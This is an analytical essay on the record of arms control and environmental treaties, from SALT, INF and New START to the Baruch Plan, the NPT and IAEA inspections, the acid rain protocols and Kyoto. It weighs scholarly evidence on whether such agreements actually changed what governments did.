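President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, less than three weeks after the United States began mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 the two countries reduced the limit to one site each. The other agreement, part of the first round of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze launchers for land-based intercontinental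 missiles for five years, at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. It also limited missile submarines.

The SALT agreements required little cooperation. Each side checked the other with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. The two sides also set up a joint commission to discuss complaints. Broader disarmament would have needed far more cooperation. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 CIA report, which concluded that thorough inspections would limit Soviet concealment but also disclose more American secrets, and a 1959 Soviet proposal to the United Nations that recognised the same difficulty. A critic of SALT would have to offer general disarmament as the better alternative, but the two governments could not have managed it.

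An American proposal to freeze missile numbers had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of the 1972 agreement to satellites, which could by then count silos reliably. Better relations can't easily explain the change, because 1964 was a calm period shortly after the two governments had banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But the Soviet Union was also far behind in missiles in 1964 and had little reason to accept a freeze. By 1972 it had caught up, so the comparison supports their theory but doesn't isolate the effect of satellites.

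The two agreements had very different effects on what the parties built. The ABM Treaty's limit on missile defences held for 30 years. The United States completed a single site in North Dakota and closed it within months, and the Soviet Union kept its one system around Moscow. Some of this restraint would have happened anyway, because interceptors of the time worked poorly and an attacker could overwhelm them cheaply. Better evidence that the treaty restrained building comes from the 1980s, when President Ronald Reagan wanted a large missile defence. Bunn (1990), in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, observed that Reagan could abandon a second SALT agreement, which the Senate had never ratified, with moderate political damage, but found it politically impossible to undo the ABM Treaty.

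The freeze on launchers achieved less, because it didn't limit warheads. Both sides fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals grew by thousands. Trachtenberg points out that the largest Soviet build-up of weapons able to destroy American missiles came after the ABM Treaty, although American officials had hoped the treaty would make such weapons unnecessary. This counts against the prediction, but doesn't show that the treaty caused the build-up. The negotiations could also raise spending at home. Perkovich quotes Senator Stuart Symington's complaint in 1972 that officials were using the talks to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures".

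The parties also did not need the shared goals that Trachtenberg thinks a treaty requires. Maurer found that Nixon's administration wanted the ABM Treaty to reduce arms, make a first strike less tempting and give the United States an advantage over the Soviet Union. Cameron (2020) argued in *What History Can Teach* that both governments also wanted to contain challenges to their joint dominance, which might have led to war between them.

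### A treaty with inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The treaty clearly removed an entire class of weapons from both arsenals.

The ban may have begun as a proposal that was not meant to succeed. According to Perkovich, hawkish administrations sometimes have to appear to pursue arms control to get Congress to fund new weapons. He gives this as one reason Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded Reagan in 1981 to propose cutting such missiles to zero. Gorbachev unexpectedly agreed six years later.

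Satellites could not verify the ban, because the missiles were small and their launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, since it would have given Soviet inspectors access to sensitive factories and stealth technology. In the second round, the United States asked for continuous access to only one missile factory. American engineers devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Some cheating would have gone undetected, but Washington judged the risk acceptable.

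The negotiators had found a way of checking compliance that did not exist when talks opened, so the attempt to reach an agreement created some of the capacity it needed. But Soviet politics also changed. Coe and Vaynman report that Gorbachev's leadership decided the military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Payne would add that the Soviet system was already changing for reasons unrelated to arms talks. Hostility and the perceived danger of inspections fell together, so the treaty fits both Gray's theory and Coe and Vaynman's. The timing counts against the strict form of the paradox, though, because the missiles still mattered when Gorbachev signed. Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan, the Berlin Wall was standing, and NATO was planning to resist a Soviet invasion.

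The inspections ended in 2001, as the INF Treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty. Perkovich, a defender of arms control, and Trachtenberg agree that Russia cheated but disagree about whether this was typical. Trachtenberg thinks it continued a long Soviet habit, and Dodge thinks that authoritarian governments generally break treaties while democracies keep them. Perkovich points out that Moscow corrected an earlier violation of the ABM Treaty, a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and that the United States left that treaty in 2002 while Russia was complying with it. He argues that when the balance of power shifts against one party, that party is likely to cheat or withdraw unless the two adjust the terms. Russia may have thought the balance had shifted against it under the INF Treaty.

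### After the Cold War

The 1990s provided the best evidence for Gray's claim that limits become unimportant among friends. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, reports that many former supporters of binding treaties decided in that decade that voluntary openness and joint projects to secure weapons could reduce nuclear dangers faster than treaties. George W. Bush's administration later came to regard formal treaties as unnecessary and even dangerous.

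Bunn argued in 1990, as the Cold War was ending, that negotiated limits would still be worth having because signed treaties are harder to reverse than promises. In 1963 and 1964 the superpowers took a series of reciprocal steps, and the only restraint that survived was the one in a ratified treaty, the ban on atmospheric tests. Treaties also give each side numbers to check, and let leaders justify cuts at home by pointing to the other side's. Bunn acknowledged that the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), then nearly complete, would cut less than the 50 per cent negotiators advertised. Because of exclusions and generous counting rules, he estimated the overall cut at 10 to 20 per cent.

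Later events partly support his argument. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents each announced large withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty, and carried out most of them, so unilateral promises can last. But nobody could inspect the results, and Western governments have argued ever since about how many such weapons Russia kept. The ABM Treaty had no expiry date, but it lasted only until a US president was willing to accept the political consequences of leaving it.

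New START, signed in April 2010 when relations were fairly good, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year in the other's territory. Both countries met the limits by February 2018, and in 2021 they extended the treaty for five years. By then Russia had annexed Crimea and relations were poor. The extension needed far less goodwill than a new treaty would have, which is consistent with Keohane's argument that regimes are easier to maintain than to create.

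Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would respect the numerical limits. For its last three years, the treaty still had limits and satellite monitoring but no inspections or data exchange. Each side became less certain of the other's numbers, but neither openly abandoned the limits during the worst period in their relations since the Cold War.

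New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. Moscow had offered to keep to the limits for a year if Washington did the same. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) that Washington had rejected the offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China. Perkovich had already described China as rapidly expanding its arsenal. Kommersant also reported that the two governments were not in talks.

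The next few years should make it clearer whether New START was restraining either country. Both hold spare warheads that they could load onto existing missiles much faster than they could build new ones. If they load them, the treaty was probably holding them back, though the United States would also be responding to China. If they don't, the limit may have required little more than each side wanted anyway. The early signs come from interested parties. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, reported a Russian ambassador's claim that Washington was not yet talking of raising its warhead numbers directly, but had confirmed that it was ready to use its reserve and refit some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons.

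In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that a replacement would need long, expert negotiations (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). When the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen in November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has consistently refused to negotiate three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

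Gray's theory explains this outcome well, since the last treaty lapsed when hostility was high and nothing has replaced it. But Washington could have accepted the one-year extension Moscow offered despite that hostility. It refused because it preferred a better agreement, which needed the consent of a third government that had already said no.

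## The Baruch Plan and the nuclear agency that was built instead

The arms treaties left the United States and the Soviet Union in charge of their own weapons, factories and uranium. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed putting all three under an international authority. The proposal failed, and in 1957 governments founded the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose powers grew over the next forty years.

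### International ownership

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, warned in September 1944 that the American and British lead in atomic weapons would last three or four years at most. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, they thought security could come only from international agreements to prevent secret research and surprise attacks. The State Department later asked a committee under Dean Acheson to design such an agreement. The committee's consultants, led by David Lilienthal and guided mainly by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, delivered *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* in March 1946.

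*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international authority own or lease all the world's useful uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself. The consultants rejected a simple ban on atomic weapons and doubted that inspectors could enforce one. Plants that make fuel for power stations can also make explosives for bombs, so an inspector who found one would have to guess what its owners intended. Under the proposal, any such mine or plant in national hands would be a breach, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others could respond in kind.

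President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June, Baruch acknowledged that building atomic plants around the world carried a danger. A country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized a working plant might need 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He therefore demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto a punishment, so Baruch wanted to remove the veto in atomic matters.

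The consultants had not proposed removing the veto over punishment, and Acheson thought that doing so would only give Moscow a reason to refuse. Only a war could punish a great power, with or without a veto. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, rejected the plan at a closed meeting of the Security Council on 24 July. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) reports the Soviet objection that decisions would be made by majority vote and that the United States controlled the majority. The vote that December supported this objection, as ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

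### Who gives up what first

Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working and governments had agreed on punishments. But one of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and bring it under control. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory and halt its secret bomb programme while the United States still held its roughly nine bombs.

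On 19 June, Gromyko presented a counter-proposal that reversed the order. Governments would sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons, destroy all stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violations. The proposal included no international inspectors, so the United States would have given up its advantage first and relied on Soviet courts to punish Soviet cheating. In 1947 the Soviet Union agreed to periodic inspections of declared plants, but it still refused international ownership and the loss of its veto. It used that veto in June 1948, when nine of the eleven Security Council members voted for the American approach.

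The dispute was an example of the sequence problem, in which rivals who would both gain from an exchange cannot agree on who gives up what first. Suppose each side gains 30 from a completed exchange, but a side that takes the other's concession and withholds its own gains 100. Cheating is then worthwhile unless each side expects lasting benefits of at least 70 from staying on good terms. If they divide the exchange into ten equal steps, a cheat can gain only 10 at a time. The temptation is greatest at the last step, when completing the exchange would bring only 3 more, so lasting benefits of 7 are enough to deter cheating throughout.

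Baruch proposed to introduce controls in stages, but the concessions in 1946 were hard to divide. A country that gives up eight of its nine bombs still has a monopoly if nobody else has any. The Soviet concession was no easier to divide, because transparency would have made the Soviets less secure. Even the first uranium surveys would have shown American bombers where to strike.

A fairer order might not have saved the plan. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

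### Would the plan have been redundant?

The redundancy objection applies to the Baruch Plan better than to any of the arms treaties. Governments would have had to let an international body run nuclear plants on their soil and accept punishment by majority vote. Baruch also argued that a country needed a guarantee against other weapons and "against war itself" before it gave up a winning weapon. Governments with such a guarantee would have had little reason to fear one another's bombs, so the plan required much of the peace that Baruch hoped it would bring.

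But peace among the signatories would not have stopped the spread of atomic weapons. In August 1946 the US Congress cut off most atomic cooperation with Britain, and in January 1947 British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. Neither ally feared an attack by the other. Britain wanted the influence that came with a bomb, and a deterrent against the Soviet Union that did not depend on Washington. An authority that owned all the uranium would have prevented the British bomb, and it would have protected everyone if a friendly government was later replaced by a hostile one. So governments able to accept the plan would still have had a use for it.

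The plan's more serious fault was that it could not be achieved, and its backers had no smaller version ready. For most of 1946, the only two offers were a ban on nuclear weapons without inspections and a world monopoly on uranium.

### The smaller institution

President Dwight Eisenhower suggested a more modest agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was established in July 1957. It promoted peaceful nuclear technology and owned no plants. Its inspectors used audits and visits to check that nobody was diverting nuclear material to weapons, but only at projects that governments placed under these safeguards. Nuclear states gave up nothing, so the sequence problem did not arise.

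The Soviet Union opposed strong safeguards until about 1963, and India complained that they discriminated against poorer countries. The agency's first rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. It extended them to large reactors in 1964 and, by 1968, to plants that process fuel. By then it had a trained staff and tested methods of accounting for uranium and plutonium, and a number of governments were used to foreign inspectors. None of this was in place in 1946.

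The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could therefore assign verification to an organisation that already did it. Gromyko, by now foreign minister, signed for the Soviet Union on 1 July 1968 (pictured in *What a Major Arms Control Treaty Teaches Us About the Iran Deal*, Defense One, 2015). Under the treaty, the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

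The superpowers could agree to this bargain while still racing each other because it mainly restricted other countries. It also postponed their own concession indefinitely, which is why non-nuclear members have complained about it ever since.

The treaty also widened what inspectors could check. Before it, a government could place one reactor under safeguards and run another without them. From the early 1970s, members without nuclear weapons had to declare all their nuclear material, so hiding any of it was a breach. But the agency spent its time checking governments' declarations rather than looking for undeclared material.

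Iraq exploited this. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraqi scientists were secretly working on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site. Enrichment turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or, if taken further, bomb material. The agency learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

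Its governing board responded in 1992 by affirming that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites, and the agency began to use satellite images and intelligence from its members. The change soon produced results, when samples taken in North Korea that year indicated that the country had separated plutonium, the other main bomb material, more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused the special inspection the agency demanded, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had found the discrepancy, but the agency's member governments could not agree on how to make North Korea comply.

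The Additional Protocol of 1997 made it routine for inspectors to search for undeclared nuclear work. Governments that adopt it report on uranium mines, enrichment research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. They also admit inspectors, usually on 24 hours' notice, to places where they have declared no nuclear material, and let them take samples to test for traces of enrichment. More than 140 states have it in force, but adoption is voluntary, and some of the states that worry inspectors most have stayed out.

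In 1961 governments argued over visits to small reactors, but by 1997 many accepted searches of places they had not declared. Experience with inspectors was one reason, along with the end of the Cold War and the shock of Iraq. The shock led to stronger inspections within six years because an agency already existed that could design them and carry them out. This supports the reply that working on an agreement can create the capacity to coordinate. But the agency never came near the authority Baruch proposed. Governments still own the dangerous plants, and the Security Council veto still protects violators with powerful allies.

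### Has the treaty prevented the spread of nuclear weapons?

President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, an article from the Washington research centre CSIS, reports that North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn from the treaty, and that no country has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

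That record is less impressive than it looks, because governments that wanted the bomb could stay out of the treaty, as India, Israel and Pakistan did. Suppose that 80 of 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 are tempted, and that half of the tempted ones will try to build a bomb whether or not they sign. All 80 uninterested countries join, along with ten of the tempted ones. Five of the 90 members then try, about 6 per cent, compared with five of the ten outsiders. Members are one-ninth as likely to try as outsiders, even though the treaty has had no effect.

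The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this bias in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each government's record of joining other treaties to estimate how much it already favoured such commitments, then compared NPT members with non-members that had similar preferences. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They thought the treaty worked by giving states better information about each other, which makes cheating riskier, and by strengthening domestic opponents of the bomb.

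Fuhrmann and Lupu's result depends on how well a government's record of joining treaties indicates whether it privately wants a bomb. A government could sign many agreements for its reputation and still want one. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes a table in which Fuhrmann and Lupu summarised 13 quantitative studies of the treaty's effect, with varying results, and questions whether statistics can settle the matter. Almost every country is now a member, which leaves few non-members for comparison. Only about a dozen governments have seriously pursued a bomb since the treaty took effect, so reclassifying one or two of them could change a study's conclusion.

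In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the superpowers enforced the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty like a cartel, working together to coerce states that would not join or comply. In their theory, this was feasible only because the treaty's bargain persuaded most states to comply voluntarily. For example, if coercing one state takes 5 units of resources and the superpowers are willing to commit 40 in total, they can coerce eight hold-outs but not 30.

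Coe and Vaynman found support for the theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and concluded that the regime had substantially reduced proliferation. An example of the kind of cooperation they had in mind came in August 1977, when the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Western governments then pressed South Africa to abandon the test. Although the superpowers had thousands of warheads aimed at each other, they cooperated because neither wanted more nuclear states.

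On this account, it is hard to say how much the treaty itself achieved, because the superpowers might have coerced some of the same countries without it. Washington, for example, had strong reasons to restrain its own allies. But the treaty reduced the number of countries they had to coerce and gave both governments a common definition of a violation. On balance, the evidence suggests that the treaty had a real effect, though nobody has measured its size convincingly.

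### The treaty under strain

In 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on a final document at their review conference, the third failure in a row after 2015 and 2022. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced on 22 May that he would not put the draft forward, and called the outcome "disastrous for this regime". According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence ruling out an Iranian bomb. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites.

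Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observed that a single regional dispute had caused each of the three deadlocks, and argued that these conferences should not focus on such disputes. The treaty's obligations and the agency's inspections do not depend on a final document, so the failures matter less than a withdrawal would. The failures may still do harm. In a study of violations of the non-proliferation regime, Kaplow (2014) found strong evidence that the regime's track record affects whether states comply later.

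Iran poses the more immediate danger. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day. Israel began bombing that morning, and the United States later joined in. Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. In November 2026 the agency still did not know where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It also could not account for the highly enriched uranium. Its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station, Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

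The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants known to be working, but it also ended the checks on what remained. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, citing its security and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes. A second war followed in February 2026. Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026) reports a ceasefire in April and a June memorandum that gave the two sides 60 days to reach a final agreement, a deadline that passed in August without one.

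The sequence problem has returned in these talks. According to diplomatic and government sources cited in Higashi's *An Iran-US deal is still possible* (2026), Washington wants a single comprehensive deal that includes the return of inspectors and the disposal of the enriched uranium, while Tehran wants to proceed in steps. In June a senior Iranian diplomat ruled out access to the bombed sites before a final agreement and practical action to end sanctions, according to Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026). Tehran has reason to worry about moving first, because the United States abandoned an earlier nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and quickly restored its sanctions, whereas Iran could not easily hide its uranium again once inspectors had found it. If Washington moved first, it would be lifting sanctions without knowing where that uranium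 was.

Some Iranian politicians want to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Lawmakers sent a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board in September (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026), and members were debating the idea in November (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). If Iran withdrew, it would no longer have to accept inspections under the treaty, and it would be the second country to leave, after North Korea.

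## Acid rain and climate treaties

Pollution treaties are easier to evaluate than the Non-Proliferation Treaty because governments report their emissions every year and several of these treaties had enough non-members for comparison. Some of the best evidence on whether agreements change what governments do therefore comes from acid rain treaties.

In the early 1990s, scholars including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes reported that governments nearly always keep their treaties, although they rarely punish one another for breaches. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administration or economic shocks, and recommended advice and openness instead of penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was high but thought this proved little about cooperation, because governments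 choose which treaties to write, and most require only small departures from what they would have done anyway.

"Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" (1996) describes an imaginary school board member who wants to know whether school orchestras need so many rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a rival district that has cut nothing. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her own orchestras may have switched to easier music. Anyone who counts treaty breaches makes the same error unless they also know how demanding the treaties are.

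Downs and colleagues defined the depth of a treaty as how far it requires members to depart from what they would have done without it. Their model of two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff suggests why governments might avoid deep treaties. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from keeping the agreement. The threat of two periods without cooperation is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent, but even a threat to end cooperation for ever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Governments that are unwilling to punish one another will therefore sign shallow treaties and keep them, so compliance will look excellent.

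This comes close to the redundancy objection, since governments can keep only the treaties that make little difference. But Downs and colleagues thought that stronger enforcement could support deeper treaties, and one of their examples was a rule for oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Owners disliked the cost, but almost all of them complied, because a port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and a day's detention cost about $20,000. A port could do this without other governments joining in, so the stricter rule needed less coordination than the one it replaced.

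### Estimating what would have happened

Researchers usually estimate a treaty's effect by comparing its members with countries that did not join. They risk crediting the treaty with differences that existed before anyone joined. This selection problem also affects studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The best-known dispute over this selection problem concerns a rule of the International Monetary Fund. Governments that accept Article VIII of its charter promise not to restrict payments for foreign trade and similar transactions. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had made the promise were less likely to impose restrictions than similar governments that hadn't. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether the promise had constrained these governments or only identified those already inclined to comply. Some influences on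 a government's decision to sign, such as a finance minister's private convictions, appear in no dataset. Von Stein used a statistical model designed to allow for such hidden causes and concluded that the promise itself had little effect.

In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening doesn't show that the treaty had no effect. They also argued that most of the gap between the two estimates came from the choice of statistical model and little from selection. After pairing signatories with similar non-signatories, they found effects close to the original ones. But this pairing, like that in Fuhrmann and Lupu's study of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, can't rule out hidden causes.

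Researchers can also compare emissions before and after a treaty. Suppose members' emissions fall from 100 to 60 while outsiders' fall from 100 to 80. In a difference-in-differences analysis, the extra 20-point fall is the estimated effect of the treaty. This estimate is correct only if members' emissions would otherwise have followed the same trend as outsiders'. If members were already cutting emissions by two points a year more than outsiders before they joined, ten more years of that trend would produce the whole 20-point difference without the treaty.

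### Sulphur

In the 1960s scientists began to connect the acid killing Scandinavian lakes with sulphur from chimneys in the rest of Europe. European and North American governments signed a convention on air pollution in Geneva in 1979, but it set no binding limits. In Helsinki in July 1985, 21 of them agreed to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States did not join, and every country that did met the target.

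In *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) compared members of the protocol with non-members among 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994. Members had cut their emissions significantly, but the protocol had made no discernible difference. The result became a standard example of a treaty that its members obeyed but did not need. However, the data began in 1980, after governments had signed the Geneva convention. If the convention had already prompted members to act, the data would not show how they behaved before.

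Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, used a much longer record, covering 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. They compared yearly percentage changes in emissions, so that members and outsiders could start from different levels and trends. They estimated that the Helsinki Protocol reduced emissions by about 3 per cent a year, which over the eight years from 1986 to 1993 would leave emissions about 22 per cent lower than otherwise. To find out how often chance alone would produce such a result, they also measured the "effects" of 1,000 fictitious protocols assigned to random countries and years. But in the published version, Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011) let each country's emissions follow its own curved trend and found no significant effect.

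Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, argued that the fitted curves had absorbed the treaties' effect. Suppose a member's emissions are steady until its government begins to act on a treaty, and then fall for ten years. A single curve fitted to the whole period will bend downwards and pass close to every point, so almost none of the fall will be attributed to the treaty. Isaksen reran the 2011 design and found that these curves were the main reason its estimated effect was small.

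Her own method builds a "synthetic" twin for each member, a weighted average of countries outside the protocol whose emissions matched that member's during the 1970s. The twin's emissions after 1980 serve as an estimate of what the member would have emitted without the protocol. By 1993, members' sulphur emissions had fallen 49 per cent from their 1980 level and their twins' had fallen 27 per cent, a gap of 22 percentage points. Isaksen (2020), the peer-reviewed version, confirmed that the protocol had cut emissions well below what they would otherwise have been.

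The result depends on the start date. Most of the gap opened within five years of 1980, by about the time governments signed the protocol in 1985 and well before it took effect in September 1987. When Isaksen measured from 1987 instead, the effect was small and insignificant. She thought governments had started early because the 1979 convention was mainly about sulphur and they could expect 1980 to be the baseline. She also acknowledged that countries whose emissions were already falling may have been more willing to ratify. These explanations are hard to tell apart. France's emissions, for example, dropped far below its twin's after 1980, but France had ordered a large fleet of nuclear reactors in the 1970s, after the first oil shock, and many of them began replacing oil and coal in those same years.

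On this evidence, the Helsinki Protocol itself probably added little. The convention and the talks around it may have added a good deal, but nobody has separated their influence from that of energy policy.

Isaksen's figures also show that a treaty's headline target can be misleading. She studied two later agreements under the same convention, the 1988 Sofia protocol on nitrogen oxides and the 1991 Geneva protocol on volatile organic compounds.

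| Protocol | Target | Estimated change without it | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, sulphur dioxide | 30% cut by 1993 | 27% fall | 49% fall |
| Sofia, nitrogen oxides | Back to the 1987 level by 1994 | 20% rise | No change |
| Geneva, organic compounds | 30% cut by 1999 (the commonest option) | 20.5% fall | 37.5% fall |

On these estimates, the Helsinki target of a 30 per cent cut was only three percentage points deeper than the cut members would have made anyway. The Sofia target was only a freeze, but it put emissions 20 points below where they would otherwise have been, because emissions from cars and power stations would have grown. The Sofia estimate is less secure than it looks. The countries used to estimate what members would have emitted without the treaty were largely Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong, which are odd matches for western Europe. The European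 Community also adopted its own rules on power stations and car exhausts in the same period. Still, a freeze can be a deeper commitment than a large cut, and nobody can tell from the treaty text alone whether it is.

The acid-rain agreements are also fairly clear evidence that working together can build the capacity to coordinate. In 1984 governments agreed to share the cost of a network that collected emissions data, measured air and rain quality, and modelled where each country's pollution landed. Ten years later, in Oslo, negotiators used such modelling to replace the Helsinki Protocol's flat 30 per cent cut with a different sulphur limit for each country, based on the damage done and the cost of preventing it. Britain, Greece, Ireland and Poland, which had not joined the Helsinki Protocol, signed the new one. Even so, Isaksen cites a calculation by Finus and Tjøtta that the Oslo targets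 were very close to what each country would have chosen out of self-interest. The governments had become much better at designing agreements but not much more willing to make sacrifices for one another.

### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set binding limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. The European Union's target was a cut of 8 per cent, the United States' 7, and Japan's and Canada's 6. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets.

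In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that spared developing countries new commitments or would seriously harm the American economy. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol could take effect only after ratification by countries responsible for 55 per cent of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36 per cent, so after it refused, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia's target was to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions had fallen by roughly a third since the Soviet economy collapsed. Ratifying in 2004 therefore required no cuts from Russia and gave it spare allowances to sell.

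Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol with a target of cutting its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. In December 2011 its government announced that it would leave, arguing that compliance would require spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on emissions credits from abroad. The treaty let any member leave on a year's notice, so Canada was out by mid-December 2012, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended, and paid nothing.

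Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent, and could not sell allowances in the meantime. But governments had to agree on the next period's targets, and no country could be given one without its consent. A country that fell short by 100 million tonnes had to make up 130 million, but could offset this by holding out for a limit 130 million tonnes looser. It could also decline a second target, as Japan and Russia did, or withdraw, as Canada did. The protocol required an amendment to make any penalty legally binding, and governments never adopted one.

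Before the protocol took effect, Barrett had criticised its design in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*. He thought the negotiators had concentrated on targets and timetables and neglected the harder problems of enforcement and participation. Governments can usually divide the cuts so that everyone is better off, with payments between them if necessary, but those payments do little to make anyone keep the agreement.

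Harstad describes another danger in agreements that governments renegotiate every few years. Kyoto's limits, for example, ran for only five years. A country that has built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to accept a tighter limit in the next round. Countries that foresee this build fewer wind farms beforehand. In some of Harstad's models, the loss leaves everyone worse off than with no agreement. The prospect of negotiations can therefore weaken the parties' ability to solve the problem as well as strengthen it.

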